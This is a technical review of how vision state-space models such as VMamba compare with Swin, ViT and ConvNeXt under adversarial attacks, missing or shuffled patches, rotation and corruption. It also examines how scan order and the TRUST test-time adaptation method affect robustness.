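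Training on adversarial images can make a network harder to fool. Malik and colleagues found that VMamba-T benefited more than Swin-T and ViT-T on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The ViT did better on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide and so give few patches. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, found that pure state-space models gain little from this training, and that adding attention greatly improves the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

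### Gradients through A, B, C and Δ

Du and colleagues investigated why VMamba resists PGD by repeating the attack with gradients blocked through one scan parameter at a time. If accuracy rises, the attack was relying on the blocked gradient. Blocking B raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Blocking C raised it by 8 to 9 points in the base models but had little effect in the smaller ones.

Blocking A changed nothing. A doesn't depend on the image, so no gradient reaches the pixels through it, and blocking it can't affect the attack. This is a simpler explanation than that of Du and colleagues, who take the result as a sign that attacks struggle to estimate A's gradient.

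Blocking Δ lowered accuracy in the small and base models, from 33.8% to 23.2% in VMamba-B, though it raised it slightly in VMamba-T. Du and colleagues conclude that Δ defends the larger models. But VMamba-B is also easier to fool than the ordinary attack suggests, because an attacker who ignores Δ does more damage. With that attack, VMamba-B's lead over Swin-B shrinks from 12.2 points to 1.6, and nobody has tried a similar adjustment to strengthen the attack on Swin.

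A misleading gradient doesn't protect a model against fog, blur or sensor noise, because these corruptions don't depend on the gradient. The outcome depends only on how the model's features respond to the damaged image. For example, MambaVision withstands fine-grained adversarial patterns better than VMamba at every size when ε is 8, but it makes roughly two to three times as many errors as VMamba on images with random Gaussian noise.

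## What happens when image patches are removed or shuffled?

VMamba copes worse than Swin when whole patches of an image are missing, but better when the same number of pixels is missing at scattered points. Both main studies found this, but they summarize it differently. Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba is more sensitive than Swin to missing patches, while Malik and colleagues conclude that state-space models are the most robust overall to them. The studies also disagree about shuffled patches, and there the results themselves differ, at least for the smaller models. Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba is more sensitive than Swin to shuffling, while Malik and colleagues conclude that state-space models withstand it better than Swin.

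### Removing patches at random

The tests come from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* by Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), who divided each image into a grid and set the pixels in some squares to zero. With half the squares removed, DeiT-S classified 70% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly. With 90% of the image removed, DeiT-B was 37% accurate.

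Naseer and colleagues attributed this to attention's ability to adjust to what an image contains. In DeiT-B, the later layers concentrated on the patches that remained. The features it used for its final decision also changed little. With half of the patches missing, their correlation with the features of the intact image was 0.77, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50. Replacing attention with a scan might lower accuracy on this test, since the scan has to pass through the blank patches.

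Malik and colleagues repeated the test with squares of four sizes, down to single pixels. The table shows accuracy with half of each image removed. On intact images, all the models score between 92% and 98%, because the 5,000 images selected for the test are easy to classify.

| Model | 16×16 pixels | 8×8 pixels | 4×4 pixels | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.1 | 85.4 | 41.6 | 18.8 |
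| VMamba-T | 86.5 | 43.1 | 10.5 | 32.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.1 | 23.9 | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| MambaVision-T | 61.8 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| ViT-T | 72.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Swin-S | 92.2 | 81.9 | 48.0 | 23.2 |
| VMamba-S | 78.4 | 44.1 | 15.8 | 41.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 74.4 | 37.9 | 6.7 | 31.8 |
| MambaVision-S | 76.1 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 24.8 |
| ViT-S | 85.1 | 25.9 | 9.0 | 23.2 |
| Swin-B | 93.3 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 31.1 |
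| VMamba-B | 90.9 | 58.3 | 11.6 | 42.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8 | 58.1 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| MambaVision-B | 78.9 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 27.9 |
| ViT-B | 89.2 | 40.0 | 15.2 | 43.3 |

The published table is easy to misread by one row. Its heading gives a range from 10% to 90% removed, but the table has ten rows, and the scores in the first row are practically the same for every size of square. That row must show results for intact images, so the sixth row shows results for 50% removed.

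Swin beats VMamba in all 81 comparisons where the missing squares are at least four pixels wide, which cover every level of removal from 10% to 90% and all three model sizes. When the missing squares are single pixels, VMamba wins all 27 comparisons. Du and colleagues also found Swin far ahead on missing patches and VMamba ahead on missing pixels.

Swin-T is slightly ahead even with only 10% of the 16-pixel squares missing, 96.8% to 96.5%, and its lead reaches 10 points when 70% are missing. Malik and colleagues therefore understate Swin's advantage when they summarize it as doing better under extreme information loss.

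VMamba-T beats ConvNeXt-T by a wide margin on this test, but VMamba-S trails ViT-S by 6.7 points with half of the 16-pixel squares removed, which contradicts the paper's claim that VMamba consistently beats ConvNeXt and ViT. ViT-T is a poor match for VMamba-T because it has only about 6 million parameters. ViT-S, with about 22 million, is much closer in size to VMamba-T, which has 30 million, and the two score almost the same, 85.1% and 86.5%.

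The broken chain that Du and colleagues worry about evidently doesn't ruin accuracy, since VMamba-T keeps far more of its accuracy than ConvNeXt-T, which has no chain to break. ConvNeXt's results also show that ResNet-50 was a poor representative of convolutional networks. With half of the 16-pixel squares missing, ResNet-50 falls to 2.4%, while ConvNeXt-B keeps 88.8%, almost the same as ViT-B.

Training can affect these results too. *TransMix* (2021) trains transformers on blends of two images, and DeiT-S trained this way did better than the ordinary DeiT-S at every level of patch removal, especially when more than 70% of the image was missing. *MixPro* (2023) reports a further improvement from a related method. The architecture was the same in all these comparisons. Differences in training are a bigger concern when comparing VMamba with ViT than with Swin, whose training recipe is similar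 to VMamba's.

### Why the size of the missing squares matters

Swin-T's accuracy falls by only 6 points when the missing squares shrink from 16 pixels to 8, while VMamba-T's falls by 43 and ViT-S's by 59. The total missing area stays the same, but the number of each model's own patches that remain intact changes.

ViT cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide. Removing half of the image in 16-pixel squares leaves half of these patches intact. Removing half in 8-pixel squares leaves only about 6% intact, because all four squares inside a patch must remain, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴. Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide, so half of them remain intact in both cases.

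VMamba v2 also starts with one position for every 4 by 4 pixels, but its two overlapping convolutions compute each position from a 7-by-7 area. That area includes three rows and three columns of neighbouring positions' pixels, so a missing square also damages some of the positions next to it. Counting these positions as damaged gives the following shares of intact patches when half of the image is missing.

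| Missing squares | ViT | Swin | VMamba v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 pixels | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 8×8 pixels | 6% | 50% | 27% |
| 4×4 pixels | under 0.01% | 50% | 6% |
| Single pixels | practically 0% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

The shares of intact patches fit much of the pattern. The change to 8-pixel squares hurts ViT most, VMamba less and Swin least. When the squares are single pixels, practically no patch stays intact in any of the models, and Swin loses its advantage.

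Swin's first layer can't be the only reason for its success, because its accuracy drops by a further 44 points when the missing squares are 4 pixels wide, even though half of its first-stage patches are still intact. Its later layers may explain the drop. Swin merges each two-by-two group of patches between stages, so its patches are 8 pixels wide in the second stage and 16 in the third, where most of its layers are. Missing 16-pixel squares leave half of the patches intact through the third stage, while missing 4-pixel squares damage most patches from the second stage on.

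ConvNeXt cuts the image into the same 4-pixel squares as Swin and also merges them in two-by-two groups, but ConvNeXt-T is only 23.9% accurate when half of the 8-pixel squares are missing. Intact patches therefore seem to help only if the token mixer can keep them separate from the blank ones. Attention can give a blank patch almost no weight, whereas ConvNeXt's filters use the same weights whether a patch is blank or intact.

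Swin's attention windows are a less convincing explanation. Swin does best when the missing squares are 8 or 16 pixels wide, but its first-stage windows are 28 pixels wide. Since 28 is not a multiple of 8 or 16, some of the squares straddle the borders between windows. The windows may still stop damage from spreading, but they don't line up with the missing squares as Swin's patches do.

Naseer and colleagues noticed that plain transformers did better when the missing squares were the same size as the models' patches or a multiple of that size. To check whether this alignment explained their results, they shifted the grid of missing squares so that it no longer matched the patches. The transformers still generally beat ResNet-50, but the accuracy of ViT-L, the largest model, dropped considerably. The researchers suggested that its size and lighter data augmentation might be the reasons.

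A similar shift would be a good test for VMamba and Swin because the standard grid favours Swin, but it probably wouldn't remove Swin's lead entirely. Du and colleagues almost certainly tested VMamba v0, whose first layer cuts the image into separate squares 4 pixels wide, as Swin's does, and Swin was still far ahead. Something after the first layer must also contribute to Swin's lead, either the scan itself or the small convolutions that VMamba uses alongside it.

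Swin does badly with missing pixels partly because it loses the intact patches it otherwise relies on. This effect of alignment also weakens Du and colleagues' inference that VMamba's lead over Swin on this test is a sign of a broader receptive field, meaning that each output draws on more of the image. ConvNeXt-T, whose filters cover only a limited neighbourhood, also beats Swin-T on the test, 26.1% to 18.8%.

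Du and colleagues found that missing pixels lowered VMamba's accuracy by up to 30 to 40 points more than missing patches did, which they attribute to errors accumulating along the scan. Malik and colleagues found a larger difference for Swin-T (72 points) than for VMamba-T (54), so scanning can't be the only cause.

Every model except Swin does better when half of an image's pixels are removed individually than when half are removed in 4-pixel squares. Removing individual pixels leaves the whole picture dark and speckled, but a network can partly restore it by averaging over neighbouring pixels. A missing 4-pixel square is harder to fill in from its surroundings.

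### Weak results for MambaVision and VMamba-S

MambaVision does worse than VMamba when patches are removed, despite its attention layers, and the gap widens quickly as more of the image is removed. With 70% of the 16-pixel squares removed, MambaVision-T has 20.7% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for VMamba-T. Among the base models, MambaVision has 43.3% and VMamba 80.0%.

Its early stages are a plausible cause. Two stages of convolutions mix the blank areas into their surroundings before the image reaches the attention layers, which leaves fewer clean patches for attention to use. Batch normalisation may also contribute, as it may with noise. ResNet-50, which also uses batch normalisation, does even worse. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

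Surprisingly, VMamba-S scores 8.1 points lower than VMamba-T when half of the 16-pixel squares are missing, even though it has more layers and is more accurate on intact images. With 90% missing, its accuracy is 16.8%, compared with 34.8% for VMamba-T. VMamba-B does better than both.

This makes size alone an unlikely explanation. The larger state in VMamba-S is not a good explanation either, since VMamba-B has the same expansion and the same number of state values per channel. The weakness appears mostly with 16-pixel squares. The two models perform about equally with 8-pixel squares, and VMamba-S does better with 4-pixel squares or single pixels.

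The result may reflect chance in training. Du and colleagues describe a more orderly pattern in which the base models lose accuracy more slowly than the smaller ones. Either way, comparing Swin-S with VMamba-S exaggerates the difference between the two designs. With half of the 16-pixel squares missing, Swin leads by 13.8 points at the small size but only 4.5 at the tiny size and 2.4 at the base size.

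### Removing the main object

Random removal selects patches regardless of whether they show the object or its background. To remove the most important patches first, Naseer and colleagues used the attention of a transformer trained with DINO, which tends to pick out the main object. They ranked the patches by the attention they received, then removed patches from the top of the ranking until these accounted for a chosen share of the total attention.

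The percentages in this test refer to foreground information, not area. Half of the information may lie in 10% of the pixels, so accuracy with 50% removed can be higher than in the random test. Malik and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Model | 30% removed | 50% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 95.3 | 91.0 | 66.4 |
| Swin-T | 95.0 | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 94.6 | 88.2 | 57.0 |
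| MambaVision-T | – | 85.0 | 45.5 |
| ViT-S | 92.7 | 85.3 | 50.2 |
| VMamba-S | 95.8 | 89.6 | 59.3 |
| Swin-S | 96.2 | 92.7 | 71.2 |
| VMamba-B | 96.7 | 92.7 | 72.9 |
| Swin-B | 96.2 | 93.0 | 73.3 |

When foreground information is removed, the description of Swin as better under extreme loss is fairly accurate. VMamba-T leads Swin-T slightly until half of the foreground information is gone and falls behind from 60%. The base models stay within about one point of each other. VMamba-S again falls well behind Swin-S.

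VMamba's better results fit the idea that it can tolerate a limited number of blank patches. When the missing patches cluster around the object, much of the background remains intact, and many scan paths outside the object have no gaps. The models still recognize most of the images, so the background must also contain useful clues, and the test partly measures how well a model can identify the object from its surroundings.

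### Shuffling the pieces

Malik and colleagues cut each image into between 4 and 256 pieces and rearranged them at random, which keeps every pixel but destroys the layout.

| Model | 4 pieces | 16 pieces | 32 pieces | 64 pieces | 256 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 95.8 | 91.7 | 85.3 | 73.7 | 15.5 |
| Swin-T | 95.4 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 95.6 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 63.3 | 7.6 |
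| MambaVision-T | 95.7 | 91.1 | 80.5 | 63.6 | 3.5 |
| VMamba-S | 96.7 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 73.7 | 13.8 |
| Swin-S | 96.1 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 75.5 | 12.8 |
| ViT-S | 92.9 | 81.2 | 64.0 | 45.2 | 3.1 |
| VMamba-B | 96.9 | 94.3 | 90.1 | 80.8 | 22.5 |
| Swin-B | 96.3 | 92.8 | 88.2 | 80.1 | 21.1 |

With up to 32 pieces, VMamba leads Swin at every model size, though often by very little. With four pieces, for example, VMamba-T leads Swin-T by about 17 of the 5,000 images. With 64 pieces, Swin leads at the tiny and small sizes. With 256, only Swin-T has a clear lead. It also beats the larger Swin models, so its 10-point margin over VMamba-T may reflect that particular set of weights more than the difference between the two designs.

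Du and colleagues found that VMamba's accuracy declined more steeply than Swin's. VMamba-T and VMamba-S fell noticeably behind once the grid was finer than 2 by 2, and the base models' accuracy began to drop sharply after 4 by 4. So on a 4 by 4 grid, their VMamba-T trails Swin-T, while the one Malik and colleagues tested leads by a point.

Grid size can't explain this particular disagreement, because both studies cut the image into 4 by 4 pieces. The choice of images might explain it. Most models stay close to their maximum on easy images when the damage is mild, which shrinks the differences between them and might hide a weakness of VMamba. The version of VMamba is at least as likely a cause. Malik and colleagues used v2, whose added MLPs or overlapping first convolutions could make it less dependent on the original layout. Testing v0 and v2 on the same shuffled images would separate the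 two explanations.

The finest grid Du and colleagues used was 14 by 14, with pieces 16 pixels wide, while the 256 pieces in the other study are 14 pixels wide. A 16-pixel piece contains whole 4-pixel patches, but the cuts between 14-pixel pieces run through about a quarter of Swin's patches and all of ViT's, so ViT-S's 3.1% with 256 pieces does not measure only its sensitivity to order. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT's accuracy peaked when the pieces matched its own patches, because the shuffle then moved patches without altering their content.

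Swin's windows could matter more for shuffled patches than for missing ones. With 64 pieces, each piece is 28 pixels wide and exactly matches a window in Swin's first stage, so some of Swin's early layers process each piece almost as if nothing had moved. This may help explain why Swin-T and Swin-S overtake VMamba at 64 pieces. But with 16 pieces, each piece matches a second-stage window in the same way, and VMamba leads at every model size.

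A coarse shuffle leaves most of VMamba's scan path undisturbed. With 16 pieces, each row of 56 positions in the first stage crosses only three joins, and the positions between joins keep their usual order. VMamba's good results with few pieces therefore don't show that it is insensitive to order. As the pieces get smaller, ConvNeXt-T, which doesn't scan, loses more accuracy than VMamba-T, so the results also don't show that VMamba depends on order more than other networks do.

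Attention does not guarantee tolerance to shuffling either. Even when the image is cut into four pieces, which splits no ViT patches, ViT-S loses 3.2 points while ConvNeXt-S loses 1.2. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT tolerated shuffling better than a convolutional network did, and that a transformer without position embeddings tolerated it better still. A plain transformer learns where patches belong, so it loses accuracy when they move.

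### What the tests say about natural corruptions

Missing pixels resemble impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. ResNet-50 and the five tiny models rank in the same order by accuracy with half of the pixels missing as they do under impulse noise on ImageNet-C. From best to worst, they are VMamba-T, ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T, MambaVision-T, ResNet-50 and ViT-T. The rankings match less closely for the larger models, but VMamba-S leads the models of its size on both tests, even when ViT-S, which may have had extra pretraining data, is included. Removing scattered pixels is therefore a reasonable proxy for at least one kind of noise.

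Frost and spatter resemble missing patches, though less strongly. Of the four hierarchical and hybrid families, Swin and VMamba rank in the top two on both corruptions at every size, as they do when half of the 16-pixel squares are missing. Because only four families are ranked, this agreement is suggestive at best.

Results on patch removal poorly predict results on other corruptions. At the tiny and base sizes, MambaVision does worst of the four families when half of the 16-pixel squares are missing, yet it has the lowest error on fog at every size. Swin does best with missing patches but badly on pixelated images. VMamba-S does much worse than VMamba-T when large patches are missing but makes fewer errors on all 19 types of corruption. *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?* tests patch removal separately from noise and blur, which seems the right approach.

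A real obstacle, such as a lamp post or another animal, can hide a whole part of an object, whereas randomly scattered black squares usually leave some of every part visible. When Naseer and colleagues cut the image into only 16 large squares, the transformers' lead over convolutional networks shrank considerably, probably because the missing squares often contained everything that identified the object.

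An obstacle also adds content of its own, and a model that can ignore a blank patch may not be able to ignore a misleading one. Du and colleagues tested an extreme case with Patch-Fool, an adversarial attack that can heavily alter a few patches. VMamba-T's accuracy was 50.7% with one patch attacked and 11.5% with four, while Swin-T's was 40.3% and 2.2%. Blanking four patches out of 196 would hardly have affected either model. Swin's advantage with blank patches therefore doesn't extend to every kind of local damage. This doesn't prove that VMamba is better at ignoring ordinary clutter, because the attack relies on gradients, which may be less useful against VMamba.

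ImageNet-C has no close equivalent to shuffling. The nearest is elastic distortion, which shifts parts of the image slightly. ViT-T and ViT-S have the lowest error on elastic distortion among the tiny and small models, but they do worst of all when the patches are shuffled.

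## Does the order of the scan affect robustness?

Changing the order in which a trained VMamba scans an image lowers its accuracy, and training a network with a different order can make a large difference on some kinds of image. There is much less evidence that the usual scans by rows and columns make VMamba vulnerable to corruption. TRUST, a method that uses alternative orders to adapt VMamba to corrupted images, raises accuracy on the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images from 38.7% to 56.1%. But most of that gain comes from updating the model on the corrupted images, which also works with the usual order.

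### Damage along the scan path

Each step of a scan builds on the steps before it, so damage might do more harm at some points of the path than at others. Malik and colleagues tested this by removing pixels along each of VMamba's four scan directions. In one version, they removed few pixels from the first patches and progressively more from later ones. In another, the share of missing pixels rose until the middle of the path and then fell. They also removed whole patches one after another.

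VMamba and ConvNeXt kept more of their accuracy than MambaVision, Swin and ViT, and the tiny and small VMamba models did best overall. ConvNeXt has no scan, so a network can do well on this test without one.

The type of damage probably explains the ranking better than the path does. When the loss is gradual, nearly every patch loses some pixels but few lose all of them. Even when the worst-hit patch is blank, about half of the image's pixels remain. Gradual loss therefore resembles removing single pixels at random, where VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T also came first and second among the tiny models. Swin coped well with blank patches because many other patches stayed intact, but gradual loss leaves very few patches intact.

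The test also can't show whether early damage is worse than late damage, because VMamba scans every path in both directions. If a path has L patches and the one at position s is damaged, the forward scan can carry the damage to the L − s patches after it and the reverse scan to the s − 1 patches before it, for a total of L − 1 whatever the value of s.

MambaVision would be a better model to test, because its scan mixer makes a single pass in one direction. If damage early in the scan were worse, removing the top of the image should hurt MambaVision more than removing the bottom. The comparison would need a network without a scan as a control, since the top and bottom of a photograph usually show different things.

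### Attacks near the centre of the image

Du and colleagues found that the position of an altered patch affects accuracy. They used Patch-Fool, an adversarial attack that heavily alters a few chosen patches, on each of the 196 patch positions in turn, with 500 images. VMamba-T's accuracy was lowest when the altered patch was near the centre. Swin-T's accuracy varied sharply from one position to the next, without a clear weak spot.

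Two of VMamba's four scans run from the top left corner of the image to the bottom right, and the other two run back again, so the centre is halfway along every path. This contradicts the explanation Du and colleagues suggest for VMamba's vulnerability at the centre, which is that its scans generally end there.

The middle of a scan path could itself be a weak point, because information travelling between two patches must pass through every patch between them on the path. On a path of L patches, the patch at position s lies between (s − 1)(L − s) pairs of other patches, a number that is zero at either end and highest in the middle. In VMamba's last stage, which has 7 by 7 positions, the centre is 25th of 49 on every path and lies between 24 × 24 = 576 pairs, about half of all pairs of other patches. The top right corner lies between 252 pairs and the top left corner between none. This count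 treats all pairs as equally important, although the state carries less information over long distances.

A simpler explanation is that objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, so an altered patch there is more likely to cover part of the object. This should make Swin more vulnerable at the centre too, but the results for Swin-T show no clear sign of that. The weakness may be there but hard to detect, because with 500 images the accuracy at each position has a standard error of about two percentage points.

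Swin's attention windows may also add variation. The windows in its first stage are 28 pixels wide and the attacked patches are 16 pixels wide, so three of every seven patches in a row straddle a border between windows. An attack on one of those patches directly affects two windows instead of one.

Testing photographs with off-centre objects would help separate the two explanations. The weak spot should move with the object if the image content causes it, and stay in the middle if the scan paths do. Blanking the patches instead of attacking them would show whether the weakness extends to ordinary damage.

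### Training with a different order

*Flatten Wisely* (Hardan, Elshenhabi et al., 2025) compared 21 scan orders for outlining tumours and stroke damage in brain MRI. The researchers used a segmentation network built from VMamba blocks and replaced its scan module with one that offers 12 paths, including rows, columns, diagonals and serpentine routes. Each network used one, two or four of these paths. The module always ran four scans, repeating paths where necessary, so every network had the same number of parameters and amount of computation.

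The scores below are Dice coefficients, which equal twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

| Dataset | Condition | Worst order | Best order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2020 | brain tumours | 0.639 | 0.753 | 0.114 |
| LGG | low-grade tumours | 0.624 | 0.746 | 0.122 |
| ISLES 2022 | stroke | 0.551 | 0.820 | 0.269 |

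A difference of 27 Dice points is very large for a change that adds no parameters. But comparing the best and worst of 21 networks exaggerates the typical effect. Even if all the orders were equally good, random variation between training runs would produce a gap of almost four standard deviations between the highest and lowest scores.

The consistency across datasets is better evidence. Hardan and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the orders on each dataset and checks whether the same ones tend to rank high, and got a p-value of 0.0016. If each dataset contributed one ranking, the test statistic of 43.9 is 73% of the maximum of 60, so the rankings were fairly similar across datasets.

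Simple scans by rows or columns consistently beat diagonal scans with breaks between the diagonals. The geometry makes this plausible. The network's first stage has a 32 by 32 grid of patches, so a scan by rows jumps to a new row 31 times, while a diagonal scan jumps to a new diagonal 62 times. Even within a diagonal, successive patches touch only at their corners.

The best scan order may depend on what the images show. *Topology-aware Mamba for Crack Segmentation in Structures* (Zuo, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses serpentine diagonal scans to find cracks in concrete and other surfaces, because cracks often follow winding paths. The network also keeps VMamba's ordinary scans and adds a convolutional branch, so its strong overall results don't show how much the new order contributes.

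Scan order seems to matter less for aerial photographs than for MRI. Hardan and colleagues cite a comparison of 22 orders by Zhu and colleagues (not the Zhu behind Vision Mamba), which found that a single left-to-right scan was enough for mapping land cover. Hardan and colleagues suggest that order could matter more in MRI because the brain has a regular structure, with nerve fibres and blood vessels that tend to run in particular directions.

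All of these comparisons use clean images. An order that gives better outlines on them may lose just as much accuracy as the others when the image is noisy. The MRI result is also a poor guide to ordinary photographs, where using four scan paths instead of one raised VMamba's clean accuracy by only 0.3 points when the model included its convolutions.

### Rotated images

Rotating an image changes the order in which a scan reaches the parts of an object. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Ring Scan*, argue that this makes ordinary scan paths fragile, and designed a network called PRISMamba to avoid the problem. It groups the positions in an image into concentric rings and scans around each ring, alternating between clockwise and anticlockwise. It then averages the outputs from each ring and runs a second scan over these averages, from the innermost ring to the outermost.

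Rotation moves a patch around its ring but not into another ring. The scan therefore processes the same patches in nearly the same cyclic order, starting from a different point. The starting point still has some effect because the state is empty there, but averaging over the ring reduces this effect.

Hsieh and colleagues tested PRISMamba and 15 other state-space networks on rotated ImageNet images. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of them.

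| Model | Upright | Rotated 30° | Rotated 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vim | 80.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| VMamba | 82.6 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| DefMamba | 83.5 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| VSSD | 83.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| PRISMamba, without channel filtering | 84.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| PRISMamba | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 |

PRISMamba's channel filter sends only the most active channels through the ring scans. The model is almost as stable without the filter, so the filter can't be the reason for the model's stability.

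The other networks lose one to two points, but the scan path may not be the main reason. Vim scans along one path, forwards and backwards, while VMamba scans by rows and columns, yet they lose almost the same amount. DefMamba adapts its path to the content of each image and does hardly any better. VSSD uses a non-causal state-space mixer, which should make it less dependent on order, but it still loses 1.1 points at 60 degrees, more than half of VMamba's loss.

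Rotation also cuts off the picture's corners and leaves blank areas in their place. If the picture keeps its scale, these areas cover the same share of the canvas at 30 and 60 degrees, about 15%, which could explain why doubling the angle makes so little difference. PRISMamba's stability under the same conditions suggests that its design helps, but the test includes no ConvNeXt, Swin or ViT, so it doesn't show that scanning networks are unusually sensitive to rotation.

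PRISMamba's result is also surprisingly good, given that the network still cuts the image into square patches. Rotating the image changes the contents of those patches, whatever the scan path. The training may have helped, because the kind of automatic augmentation that Hsieh and colleagues used normally includes moderate rotations. An independent test would be useful.

When the same study blanked out one square area of each image, VMamba lost up to 1.3 points and PRISMamba up to 0.6. However, the areas are described inconsistently. According to the table's caption, blanking a sixteenth of the image hurt every model more than blanking a quarter, but according to the text, larger areas did more harm. PRISMamba's lead may be real, but it is unclear how much of the image was missing.

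### How TRUST uses alternative orders

Researchers can also change the scan order after training a network. *TRUST* (Dastani, Bahri and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does this as part of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to new images without using their labels.

VMamba's token mixer scans left to right (a), top to bottom (b), right to left (c) and bottom to top (d), then adds the four results. Dastani and colleagues describe the four scans as sharing one state-space model, but then changing their order would have no effect on the sum. Each direction must have some weights of its own. If F₁ to F₄ are the scans with these four sets of weights, the usual order gives

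F₁(a) + F₂(b) + F₃(c) + F₄(d)

and the order "badc" gives

F₁(b) + F₂(a) + F₃(d) + F₄(c)

The paths themselves stay the same. Only the pairing of weights and paths changes, and there are 24 possible pairings.

TRUST first runs the model with each of these orders and calculates the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class. It then keeps the orders with the lowest entropy, usually six, which are the ones where the model is most confident.

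It then adapts the model to each batch of test images. For each chosen order, the model classifies the images, and TRUST treats the most likely class for each image as its correct label, called a pseudo-label. TRUST makes one training update towards the pseudo-labels, changing only the state-space parameters in the scan modules, and saves the resulting weights.

Finally, it averages the saved weights and uses the averaged model to classify the same images again in the usual scan order. The paper calls this a weighted average, but its formula counts every set of weights equally.

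### Where the improvement comes from

Dastani and colleagues tested TRUST on ImageNet-C and on CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, which apply the same 15 types of corruption to small images in 10 and 100 classes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent at the highest severity. TENT is an older adaptation method that makes predictions more confident by adjusting the normalisation layers.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
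|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba without adaptation | 65.9 | 41.2 | 38.7 |
| TENT | 66.5 | 41.8 | 41.7 |
| TRUST in the usual order only | 74.2 | 49.8 | 53.4 |
| TRUST | 77.5 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| TRUST, reset after every batch | 66.2 | 41.7 | 39.9 |

TRUST gains 17.4 points on ImageNet-C, 14.7 of them without any change in scan order. The alternative orders and the averaging add the other 2.7 points, or 16% of the gain. They account for 28% of the gain on CIFAR10-C and 34% on CIFAR100-C.

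Accuracy also depends on which parameters a method updates. When Dastani and colleagues used TENT to update the scan modules instead of the normalisation layers, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 41.7% to 44.3%. The same change raised TRUST's accuracy much more, from 44.8% to 56.1%.

Even the last 2.7 points may not come entirely from the new orders, because using six orders also means making six updates per batch. Dastani and colleagues tried to rule this out on CIFAR10-C by repeating the same order several times and averaging the weights. This gave 69.6%, compared with 75.6% for different orders. But 69.6% is also well below the 74.2% that TRUST reached in the usual order without averaging, and the control is weak because it isn't clear why repetition did so much harm.

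A second alternative kept the different orders but averaged the models' predictions instead of their weights. It reached 68.1%. Ordinary image augmentations also helped little. Rotation, cropping and colour changes gave between 65.9% and 68.3%.

TRUST's gains build up over many batches. It carries its updated weights from one batch to the next and returns to the original model only when the type of corruption changes. ImageNet-C has 50,000 images for each corruption at each severity, or about 390 batches of 128. When Dastani and colleagues reset the model after every batch, the improvement on ImageNet-C shrank from 17.4 points to 1.2. The method therefore suits a camera with a lasting defect much better than a collection of images each damaged in a different way.

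The unadapted VMamba in this study also differs from the standard one in using batch normalisation, which relies on averages stored during training. Its 38.7% may therefore not reflect how the standard VMamba would do at the highest severity.

### Does the usual order cause the problem?

Dastani and colleagues argue that a fixed scan order makes VMamba vulnerable because a damaged patch always enters the recurrence at the same step. Damage that enters early can affect many later updates. Changing the order would move the damage to another step, so adaptation and averaging could cancel some of its effect.

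Reordering VMamba's four scan paths changes which weights process a damaged patch early, but not how many scans reach it early. In the first stage, for example, all 24 arrangements put the top left patch first on two of the paths and last, at step 3,136, on the other two.

The results for individual corruptions don't fit the argument very well either. Moving damage to a different step of the scan should help most when the damage covers only part of the image, as frost does. But on ImageNet-C, the alternative orders and averaging raise accuracy by only 0.2 points on frost, compared with 4.7 on changed contrast and 4.5 on defocus blur, both of which affect every patch. On the two CIFAR datasets, the gain on frost is closer to average.

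More likely, the different orders help by producing slightly different models, whose average is less affected by any one model's mistakes. Dastani and colleagues also offer this explanation, and they found that the adapted weights stayed close together, which makes averaging them more likely to work. If this is the main benefit, TRUST uses the scan order as a convenient source of variety, and its success doesn't show that the usual order was the problem.

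Changing the scan order for the final prediction clearly lowers accuracy. On CIFAR10-C, the adapted model is 77.5% accurate in the usual order but 71.6% accurate with "badc", which swaps rows and columns. Each set of weights has evidently specialised in the direction it had during training. Breaks in the path can't explain the drop, because each set still processes the whole image along an unbroken path.

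Adapting with the wrong scan orders lowers accuracy even more. When Dastani and colleagues used the orders with the highest entropy, accuracy on CIFAR10-C fell to 53.4%, 12.5 points below the unadapted model. A likely reason is that the model trains on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions, so if it classifies images badly in an unfamiliar order, it trains on its mistakes.

Adaptation can also hurt when the original model already does well. In a segmentation test on corrupted images from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, TRUST raised the average score from 39.8 to 45.4. But it lowered the score from 76.5 to 66.4 for changed brightness, from 70.7 to 63.4 for fog and from 59.2 to 48.6 for JPEG compression.

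The benefits extend to some other image changes. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, accuracy rises from 31.3% without adaptation to 39.7% with adaptation in the usual scan order and 44.3% with the full method. On sketches, the alternative orders add only 0.4 points.

### The cost of extra orders

Using more scan orders helps up to a point. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rises from 54.4% with two orders to 56.1% with six, then drops to 55.5% with eight. Accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets still improves slightly with eight.

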